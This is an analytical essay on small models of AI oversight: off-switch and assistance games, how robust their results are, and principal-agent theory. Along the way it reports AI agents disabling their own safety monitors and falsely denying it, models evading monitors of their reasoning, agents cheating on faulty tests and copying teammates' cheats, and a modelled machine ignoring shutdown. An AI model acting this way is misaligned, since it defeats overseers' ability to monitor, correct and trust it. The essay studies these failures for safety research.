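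The match is uncertain because other mechanisms could produce the same behaviour. The agents might have a tendency to evade monitoring, or they might have weakened it as a by-product of the task, like the detour in Hudson's model. The false denial is also hard to reconcile with an innocent misreading. In its report, which ABC News summarises, OpenAI suggested that the behaviour could be "benign" over-persistence but said it had no satisfying explanation yet. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) adds that the company had seen several other cases of agents launching software with monitoring switched off. A useful experiment would be to give agents the same instructions with a component unrelated to oversight. If they removed it just as readily, a misreading would be the more likely explanation.

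One of the two agents ran on GPT-6 Astra. In a safety overview of that model, OpenAI reports fewer breaches of security and safety rules in its alignment tests than with GPT-5.6 Sol, so a better average did not rule out this failure. OpenAI also found that models of this class could evade monitors of their written reasoning when researchers instructed them to try. Such reasoning is important evidence about why a model resisted, so this finding is a problem for the experiments too.

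### Good behaviour alone, bad behaviour in groups

Most of these tests examine one agent at a time. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied whether how an agent behaves alone predicts how it behaves in a group. The study covers 17 experiments with 20,111 agents and measures cheating, so it bears on deference only by analogy. Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that no correct solution could pass. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass the test and told agents to report any task they couldn't complete as specified.

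In the first experiment, 7 per cent of agents cheated when working alone. In teams with a shared record of accepted and rejected work, 94 per cent of agents who saw a teammate's accepted cheat also cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those who saw only honest work. Rejecting cheats gave limited protection. When an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat, 34 per cent of the agents who saw one still cheated. In networks of 256 agents, where work was not labelled, 44 per cent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others.

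Some of the difference between lone agents and teams came from the instructions. In the teams' first round, when the record was still empty, 33 per cent already cheated. Vaid traced this to one sentence saying that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. When lone agents received the same sentence, 30 of 68 cheated. They seem to have taken a description of the marking system as permission, much as OpenAI's agents did with routine instructions.

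Cheating did not always spread or last. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. In the large networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on a second problem. When an honest agent posted a warning in the team chat, cheating fell to 20 per cent if the cheat was unlabelled in the record, but only to 82 per cent if it was already marked as accepted. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, so the rates may not apply to other work.

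Agrawal and colleagues' result on group corrigibility, that machines which defer alone may not defer together, has the same general form but a different cause. In their advertising example, one machine's campaign changes the value of the other's. Vaid's agents worked on private copies of the problem, so a teammate's cheat did not change the value of their own work. But the cheat showed them a method that passed the test, and often showed that the system would accept it. A model of several machines that includes only their payoffs would leave out this kind of influence.

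### An assistance game with real players

The systems above learned in ways that have little to do with assistance games. In *AssistanceZero*, Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues trained an assistant directly on one, set in the video game Minecraft. A player builds a house from a plan that the assistant can't see, so the assistant has to infer the plan from what the player does. Both receive the same reward, which is 1 for each correct change to a block and −1 for each wrong one.

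A standard learning algorithm produced an assistant that built almost nothing. Most of its guesses early in training were wrong and lost points, so it learned to stay idle. The new algorithm separates predicting the goal from deciding what to do. With a simulated player, its assistant built about 26 per cent of the house and reduced the number of actions the player took from 245 to 179. Real participants rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate a human helper and 4.0 for an expert human.

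Two conclusions from the small games carried over. An assistant that was uncertain about the goal learned from corrections. When a participant removed one or two misplaced blocks, the assistant removed others like them. The shared payoff also mattered. In one attempt to fix the standard algorithm, the researchers rewarded the assistant only for its own actions. They warn that this could be dangerous, because the assistant might then gain by preventing the human from acting.

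Laidlaw and colleagues trained one simulated player to approximate noisy rationality, the usual model of human error. It predicted real players' actions far worse than a simulated player that imitated recordings of people, and it built houses much faster than people do. The best assistants were trained with a player that combined imitation with planning, which supports the earlier warnings about relying on a convenient formula for human behaviour.

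The Minecraft game doesn't test the central claim about off switches, because it has no switch and the assistant never has to ask before acting. The problem of a missing hypothesis doesn't arise either, because the assistant assigns probabilities to every type of block at every location and can therefore represent any house. A wrong block lowers the score by one point and takes one action to remove, so the assistant can sensibly build first and accept correction afterwards, whereas an off switch matters most when a mistake can't be undone.

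## How to build and judge a small model of oversight

Experiments can test some predictions about oversight, but many important questions concern machines that nobody has built yet or accidents that nobody would stage. Researchers will go on using small models for these questions, so it matters what conclusions such models can support. *Chameleons* (Pfleiderer 2020), a paper on the misuse of theory in finance and economics, treats a theoretical model as an argument that certain conclusions follow from certain assumptions. A model may be worth keeping because its logic is correct, but anyone who wants to apply it also needs reasons to think its assumptions fit the world.

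### What a small model can establish

A model can prove that something is possible. The File Deletion game of Garber and colleagues proves that a machine can have a reason to bypass a perfectly rational person whose payoff it shares. A model can also expose a gap in an argument. Carey's faulty machine is unsure what people want and still ignores an order to shut down, so uncertainty about what people want doesn't alone guarantee that a machine will accept shutdown.

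A modeller can find out what a result depends on by changing one assumption and holding the others fixed. For example, replacing the rational Alice with a coin flip showed that the off-switch theorem depends on the link between her answer and the value of the action, U. A model can also support a guarantee within stated limits, as in Nayebi's model, where the machine asks before it acts as long as the task reward stays within known bounds.

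None of these results shows how often something happens. One example of a machine that bypasses a rational human refutes the claim that no such machine is possible, but it doesn't show how common such machines would be. Likewise, a guarantee proved for every belief within some bound doesn't show how many real beliefs lie within it. Estimating a frequency requires a further premise about which cases are common, and toy models rarely contain one.

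### Neth's dilemma

Neth sees a dilemma for anyone who wants to prove that AI agents will always defer. The proof needs assumptions about how the agents make decisions and what they know. Strong assumptions, such as perfect access to people's preferences, lead to interesting guarantees, but few real agents may satisfy them. Weak assumptions cover many more agents but prove little. For example, an agent that assigns any probability to misleading answers may not always defer. Assumptions in between might cover almost every plausible design and still prove something useful, but Neth thinks it is unclear whether anyone will find them, because people know so little about what advanced agents will be like.

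A modeller can soften the dilemma by asking how much error the result can tolerate instead of asking for a yes or no. In the original hotel example, Rob defers as long as no more than about 31 per cent of Alice's answers are misleading. This assumption is quite weak because it only limits how often Alice errs, and the conclusion is still useful.

A designer can also treat the assumptions as a specification. An engineer can prove that a bridge design will stand even if most existing bridges don't use it. Designers can use Nayebi's proof in this way because it specifies which weights to use. But a specification is only useful if somebody can meet it, and nobody can build a machine that always updates its beliefs exactly.

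Neither move answers Neth's objection about the prior, because the tolerance itself depends on what Rob believes about the hotel.

### Different models of the same problem

Biologists faced a similar choice in the 1960s. In *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology*, Levins (1966) wrote that a complete model of several interacting, evolving species might need 100 simultaneous equations and hundreds of parameters, some of which would each take a lifetime to measure. Even if someone solved the equations, the answer would mean nothing to a human reader. Levins argued that modellers have to sacrifice one of generality, realism and precision.

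The off-switch theorem sacrifices realism, because its human never errs and its game lasts one round. In return, it covers every belief the machine might have and gives an exact formula for Δ, the incentive to defer. Levins preferred to sacrifice precision and predict only whether one quantity rises or falls as another increases. That would often be wise for models of oversight too. For example, it is safer to conclude that Rob asks less as it becomes more confident than that Rob stops asking at 1.2 per cent.

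Any simplified model leaves some doubt about whether a result comes from the essentials or from the simplifications. Levins compared the danger to examining a map under a microscope, which shows only the fibres of the paper. He proposed studying one problem with several models that share a central assumption but simplify other things differently. If the models agreed, he called the result a robust theorem.

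He used three models to argue that species evolve to tolerate a broader range of conditions when their environment is uncertain. The first had two distinct environments, the second had a continuous range of them, and the third added a simple genetic mechanism. All three supported the conclusion.

His example of a fragile result is the claim that species with a high rate of increase have smaller populations on average. Levins says that this follows from a standard equation in which a population x grows at the rate

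rx(K − x)/K

where r is the rate of increase and K is the number that the environment can support. But subtracting a term px, for deaths from other predators, can reverse it. If K is constant, the population then settles at K(1 − p/r), which rises with r.

We can test the hotel example in the same way by changing the shape of Rob's belief. Neth used a flat range of values, while Agrawal and colleagues derived their formula for a bell curve. Both calculations below assume that Alice is noisily rational and that asking carries no penalty. The bell curves have the same mean and spread as the flat ranges. The comparison is a new calculation that does not come from either paper.

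| Rob's belief | Largest β Rob tolerates, flat range | Largest β Rob tolerates, bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Mean 10 (flat range from −40 to 60) | about 43 | about 42 |
| Mean 40 (flat range from −10 to 90) | about 6.6 | about 10.4 |

Under either shape, the more confident Rob tolerates much less error, but exactly how much depends on the shape. A bell curve leaves some chance of hotels that Alice would hate, whereas the flat range has nothing worse than −10, so the Rob with the bell curve has more to gain by asking. The figure of 6.6 therefore reflects a modelling choice and is not a general fact about confident machines.

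### Which assumptions matter

Kuorikoski, Lehtinen and Marchionni (2010), in *Economic Modelling as Robustness Analysis*, distinguish assumptions by the job they do. Substantial assumptions describe the mechanism that the modeller wants to study. Galilean assumptions isolate it by setting other known influences to zero. Tractability assumptions are there only to make the mathematics manageable. The off-switch game has examples of each:

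| Type of assumption | Example from the off-switch game | What it suggests if changing it reverses the result |
|---|---|---|
| Substantial | The human's answer carries information about U | The mechanism is absent |
| Galilean | Asking is free | Another influence can outweigh the mechanism |
| Tractability | The machine's belief is a bell curve | The result may be an artefact of the mathematics |

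Kuorikoski and colleagues regard a reversal as a serious problem for the theory only when a tractability assumption causes it. Their example is Paul Krugman's model of why industry gathers in one region. To avoid modelling a transport industry, Krugman assumed that part of every shipment melts away on the journey, like an iceberg. Later models used ordinary transport costs and reached the same main conclusion, so the conclusion didn't depend on the melting assumption. Other economists added a cost for transporting farm products, which the original model had ignored, and found that industry stayed spread out when that cost was high. The original mechanism was still at work, but another force could outweigh it.

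Many of the reversals in the off-switch literature are similar. A penalty for asking, a second machine or a hundred further rounds can make Δ negative even though Alice's answer carries the same information. These results refute the claim that a machine will always defer, but not the claim that informative answers give it a reason to defer.

An assumption's type isn't always obvious. The guarantee for every possible belief depends on the human being perfectly rational, even though that assumption looks like a convenience. Kuorikoski and colleagues accept that modellers may have to reclassify an assumption after seeing what happens without it.

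Critics doubt that this procedure can confirm anything about the world. Kuorikoski and colleagues discuss Orzack and Sober's objection that models may agree only because of something they share. They give a possible example in which many biological models agreed that natural selection between groups has no effect. According to William Wimsatt, this result was an artefact of a hidden assumption they all shared.

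Odenbaugh (2013), in *Robustness Redux*, adds that when a modeller replaces a worrying assumption, the replacement is either true or another idealisation. If it is true, the modeller could have used it from the start and had no need to test for robustness. If it is an idealisation, the modeller has replaced one false assumption with another.

Kuorikoski and colleagues reply that different false assumptions distort a model in different ways, so a result that survives several of them probably doesn't depend on any one. They require that the modeller have no reason to expect the replacement assumptions to cause the same error, and that the substantial assumptions have some support of their own. *Incredible Worlds, Credible Results* (Kuorikoski and Lehtinen, 2009) describes robustness analysis as a way to check how reliable an inference is. In *Epistemic value of independent lies*, Harris lists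 philosophers on both sides and says the dispute continues.

The critics' case is strong for models of oversight, because almost every machine in this literature has an explicit prior and maximises expected utility. If that describes trained systems poorly, the models could all agree and all be wrong. But comparing flat ranges with bell curves did reveal a number that nobody should trust, without any data about the world. Robustness analysis is therefore better at finding faults in a model than at confirming the results that survive it.

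### Was anyone misled?

Even a robust result is about a model. In *Credible worlds*, Sugden (2001) argues that economists' models describe imaginary worlds that the modeller has built. One of his examples is Thomas Schelling's model of racial segregation, which places people on a checkerboard. Drawing a conclusion about a real city from the checkerboard takes induction rather than deduction. Sugden thinks people can make this inference with more confidence if the model is a credible account of what could have been true.

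By this standard, some of the oversight models do well. It is easy to believe in a customer who misreports what she wants or a programmer who types a plus instead of a minus. But a familiar story can make people overlook the assumptions behind it. Pfleiderer calls a model a chameleon if its assumptions have dubious connections to the real world but people apply its conclusions without enough scrutiny. In his account, which Foss (2014) quotes in *Chameleon Models and Their Dangers*, this begins when somebody builds a model whose terms seem to refer to real things and whose assumptions are not unrealistic enough to dismiss out of hand. A game with a "robot", a "human" and an "off switch" fits that description.

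There is little sign that the off-switch game misled Hadfield-Menell and the paper's other authors. They relaxed the assumption of a rational human in the same paper and listed much of what they had left out. Gleave, who co-wrote one of the critiques, has said in their defense that, as far as Gleave knew, they had never believed assistance games would solve corrigibility under the conditions Carey introduced. Gleave also pointed out that any method can fail if people implement it wrongly, so Carey's examples are not by themselves a reason to abandon assistance games.

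Later technical papers have mostly stated the conditions too. For example, Garber and colleagues say that the machine has no incentive to avoid shutdown when it serves a "fully-informed rational human".

Broader descriptions of the result are easier to criticise. According to Neth, Stuart Russell saw the theorem as an important step towards "provably beneficial AI". A reader could easily take this phrase to mean that a machine's uncertainty would protect people even if its designers got its beliefs wrong, a conclusion Neth rejects. The original paper's advice to give machines an "appropriate" level of uncertainty also goes beyond its model, since a designer can't work out from a one-round game with one action what level is appropriate for a real assistant.

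Nobody seems to have surveyed readers, so it is unknown whether many drew the stronger conclusion. Some may have made the opposite mistake and dismissed assistance games altogether because of a few counterexamples, which also confuses what can happen with what usually happens. Gleave thought that most people on the forum LessWrong had a low opinion of assistance games because the machines in them are not corrigible.

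Words with both a technical and an everyday meaning cause part of the trouble. The abstract of *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* described a safety layer that adds corrigibility to "arbitrarily advanced" agents. Its author meant that an idealised agent provably has six formal properties in a large set of non-hostile universes. Two critics objected that the abstract seemed to offer a method for making real advanced systems accept correction, which would have been an enormous breakthrough. One of them suggested writing the names of formal quantities in capitals, such as POWER, so that readers don't confuse them with the everyday concepts. The author thought this departed too far from normal mathematical writing. An easier precaution is to state the conditions in the same sentence as the conclusion.

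### Models that assume the answer

Economists have many models of people who don't do what others want. In a principal-agent problem, a principal, such as the owner of a firm, delegates work to an agent whose interests differ and whose conduct the principal can't fully observe. The agent's gain at the principal's expense is called an agency rent.

In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse*, Robin Hanson argued that Paul Christiano's scenario, in which AI systems gradually gain influence until people lose control, doesn't fit what economists have found about agency failures. In *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI*, Carlier and Davidson examined whether the economic models can support that argument.

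They concluded that the models don't contradict Christiano's scenario but provide little evidence about it. Agency rents measure what an agent gains while doing the job. If a guard saves up his wages, buys a gun and shoots his employer, the employer's loss is not an agency rent. In Christiano's scenario, most of the harm comes from what AI systems later do with the influence they have gained, which the models leave out.

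The models are even less informative about accidents in which a machine does something harmful that nobody anticipated. In an example Carlier and Davidson take from Russell, people ask a machine to make the oceans less acidic, and it invents a catalyst that works but uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere. The great majority of principal-agent models assume that the principal knows every action the agent could take. This assumption rules out such accidents from the start, so the models can't show that they are unlikely.

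Carlier and Davidson searched extensively and asked several specialists, but found only two papers in which the principal is a more limited reasoner than the agent. A reader pointed out that they hadn't described their search, which matters for a claim that few such papers exist. Carlier and Davidson also warn that small changes in assumptions can completely change the conclusions in this field.

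A few economists have built models in which the principal is unaware of some of the agent's actions. Carlier and Davidson doubt that such models would help. If the agent has a profitable and harmful action that the principal doesn't know about, the agent will take it, which is clear without a theorem. People disagree about whether real designers will overlook such an action, and a model can't settle that because it assumes the answer.

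Hanson replied in the comments that the same complaint applies to theory in any field, since conclusions always depend on assumptions. He added that supply and demand is a useful model even though its conclusions follow almost immediately. Both points are fair, and sensitivity to assumptions doesn't by itself discredit a theory. But his reply doesn't answer Carlier and Davidson's narrower objection that a model which assumes the principal knows all the agent's options provides no evidence that she does.

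They are more hopeful about using new agency models to estimate how much AI systems could gain at their users' expense, which would depend on how well people can monitor the systems, how complex the tasks are and how much the systems compete. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) goes further and argues that this framework is the best way to study groups of language-model agents, because these agents have private information and may have goals of their own. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, recommend the related study of contracts that leave some situations unspecified.

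Carlier and Davidson's objection also applies to the off-switch game. The game assumes that the machine gets whatever payoff the human gets, so its theorem is no evidence that a trained machine will care about the human's payoff. Principal-agent models assume that the principal and agent have different interests, and usually that the principal knows the agent's options. Assistance games assume a shared payoff and are used to study what the machine has yet to learn. A researcher who uses only one of these frameworks will tend to overlook the failures it excludes.

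### Six checks

The reversals and repairs in this literature suggest six checks for anyone who builds or reads a small model of oversight:

1. Change each assumption by degrees, and report how far it can move before the conclusion fails.
2. Change several assumptions together, because a result that survives each change separately may not survive them all at once.
3. Include the designer's own mistakes. A machine's calculation can't reveal the harm from a belief that the machine treats as certainly correct.
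4. Report how often the machine defers separately from how well the human does.
5. Ask whether a counterexample is natural, meaning that similar cases would often arise, or whether it needs carefully chosen numbers or an artificial rule.
6. Name an observation that would count against the model.

### An audit of the hotel example

Neth varied ε, the probability that Alice's answer is misleading, but assumed that asking her has no cost. The audit below is a new calculation that adds a cost c for each question to his two versions of the example.

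For the less confident Rob, whose range runs from −40 to 60, deferring is worth 18 − 26ε − c and booking without asking is worth 10. It therefore defers if

26ε + c ≤ 8

For the confident Rob, whose range runs from −10 to 90, the two values are 40.5 − 41ε − c and 40, so it defers if

41ε + c ≤ 0.5

The table gives the highest rate of misleading answers at which each Rob still asks:

| Cost of a question | Less confident Rob | Confident Rob |
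|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30.8% | 1.2% |
| 0.25 | 29.8% | 0.6% |
| 0.5 | 28.8% | 0% |
| 1 | 26.9% | Never asks |
| 4 | 15.4% | Never asks |
| 8 | 0% | Never asks |

The less confident Rob would tolerate an error rate of 20 per cent if asking were free, or a cost of 4 if Alice never misled it. It doesn't tolerate both at once, since 26 × 0.2 + 4 = 9.2, which is more than 8. A modeller who tested each change separately would miss this. The error rate and the cost may also be linked. If a clearer question costs Rob 1 more but halves the error rate from 20 to 10 per cent, deferring becomes worth 1.6 more than before.

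**The designer's mistake.** Suppose asking is free and 2 per cent of Alice's answers are misleading. By booking without asking, the confident Rob gains her 0.32 on average if its own belief is right, but loses her 7.48 if the less confident Rob's belief is right. Let q be the designer's probability that Rob has the wrong one of these two beliefs. Making Rob ask is better for Alice if

7.48 × q > 0.32 × (1 − q)

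which holds when q is above about 4 per cent. If each question costs 1, it holds when q is above about 17 per cent.

So a designer can have good reason to make Rob ask even though Rob calculates that it shouldn't. The designer could also build this doubt into Rob's beliefs, so that Rob would decide to ask by itself. Neither method protects Alice from an error the designer hasn't thought of, such as Carey's misplaced sign.

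If asking is free, the confident Rob switches from always asking to never asking as the error rate passes 1.2 per cent. According to Rob's belief, Alice's average payoff at that point is 40 whether he asks or not. A graph of how often Rob defers would therefore drop sharply there, while a graph of her average payoff would show no jump.

The risks Alice faces do change. While Rob asks, she ends up in a hotel she dislikes about once in 800 bookings, and misses one she would like about 1 per cent of the time. Once Rob stops asking, she misses none, but one booking in ten is at a hotel she dislikes. The two arrangements are equally good only if Rob's numbers are right. If Alice doubts them, she has reason to prefer the one in which Rob asks.

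**Is the confident Rob typical?** Suppose Rob's belief always covers a range of 100 units, as in both examples, its mean is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 50, and asking carries no penalty. Rob then acts without asking in about 37 per cent of cases if 5 per cent of answers are misleading, and in about 18 per cent of cases if 1 per cent are.

These figures follow from the assumption that every mean is equally likely, which no evidence supports, so they are not the missing frequencies, even though they look like them. To replace that assumption, somebody would have to record what a real assistant expects each action to be worth before it asks, and then record how the person judges the result.

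According to the formula, raising the error rate by one percentage point affects the less confident Rob as much as raising the cost of a question by 0.26. An experimenter could test this by varying both for a trained assistant. If the assistant asked an overseer who answers at random as often as it asked a reliable one, it could not be asking because her answers are useful. It might be asking out of a habit acquired in training, and the formula would then be a poor guide to when it would stop.

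Hatcher and Minford (2023), in *Chameleon models in economics*, think that economists should judge doubtful models by rigorous tests of this sort, and they reject Pfleiderer's proposal to filter out models with unrealistic assumptions beforehand. Their advice is practical for present-day assistants. But if a machine might do something irreversible, the decisive test of a model could be the accident itself, so people have to rely more on judging the model's assumptions.

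### The critics' models under the same checks

A counterexample is also a toy model whose author chose the numbers. Neth's limit of 1.2 per cent depends on the numbers he chose. He also claims that for any error rate above zero, some belief will end deference, and this more general claim doesn't depend on those numbers.

Carey's game does well on the first and third checks, because the machine still disobeys when the payoffs change a lot and the game is about a designer's mistake. Evidence against the model is harder to specify. One fair test would be to plant errors in the rewards of many trained systems and measure how often the errors also stop those systems from obeying. Finding that one company's systems obey shutdown orders would not refute the model, because Carey assumed that most machines work properly.

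Garber and colleagues acknowledge that they simplify by assuming that asking carries no penalty, the game lasts one step, and the human is rational. They also report payoffs separately from deference. Their File Deletion game is less sensitive to its exact payoffs than it may look. Running legacy code on version 1.0 of the operating system has a payoff of 3 in their table, but the machine would still run legacy code without asking if that payoff were anything above 1.

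The interface matters more, because always asking becomes optimal if the machine can tell the human which type of code it has. But this fix also assumes that asking doesn't reduce the payoff. If each question reduces it by c, always asking earns 2 − c, while asking only about modern code, which halves the number of questions, earns 7/4 − c/2. If c is above 1/2, the machine again does better to run legacy code without asking, even though it could tell the human which type it has.
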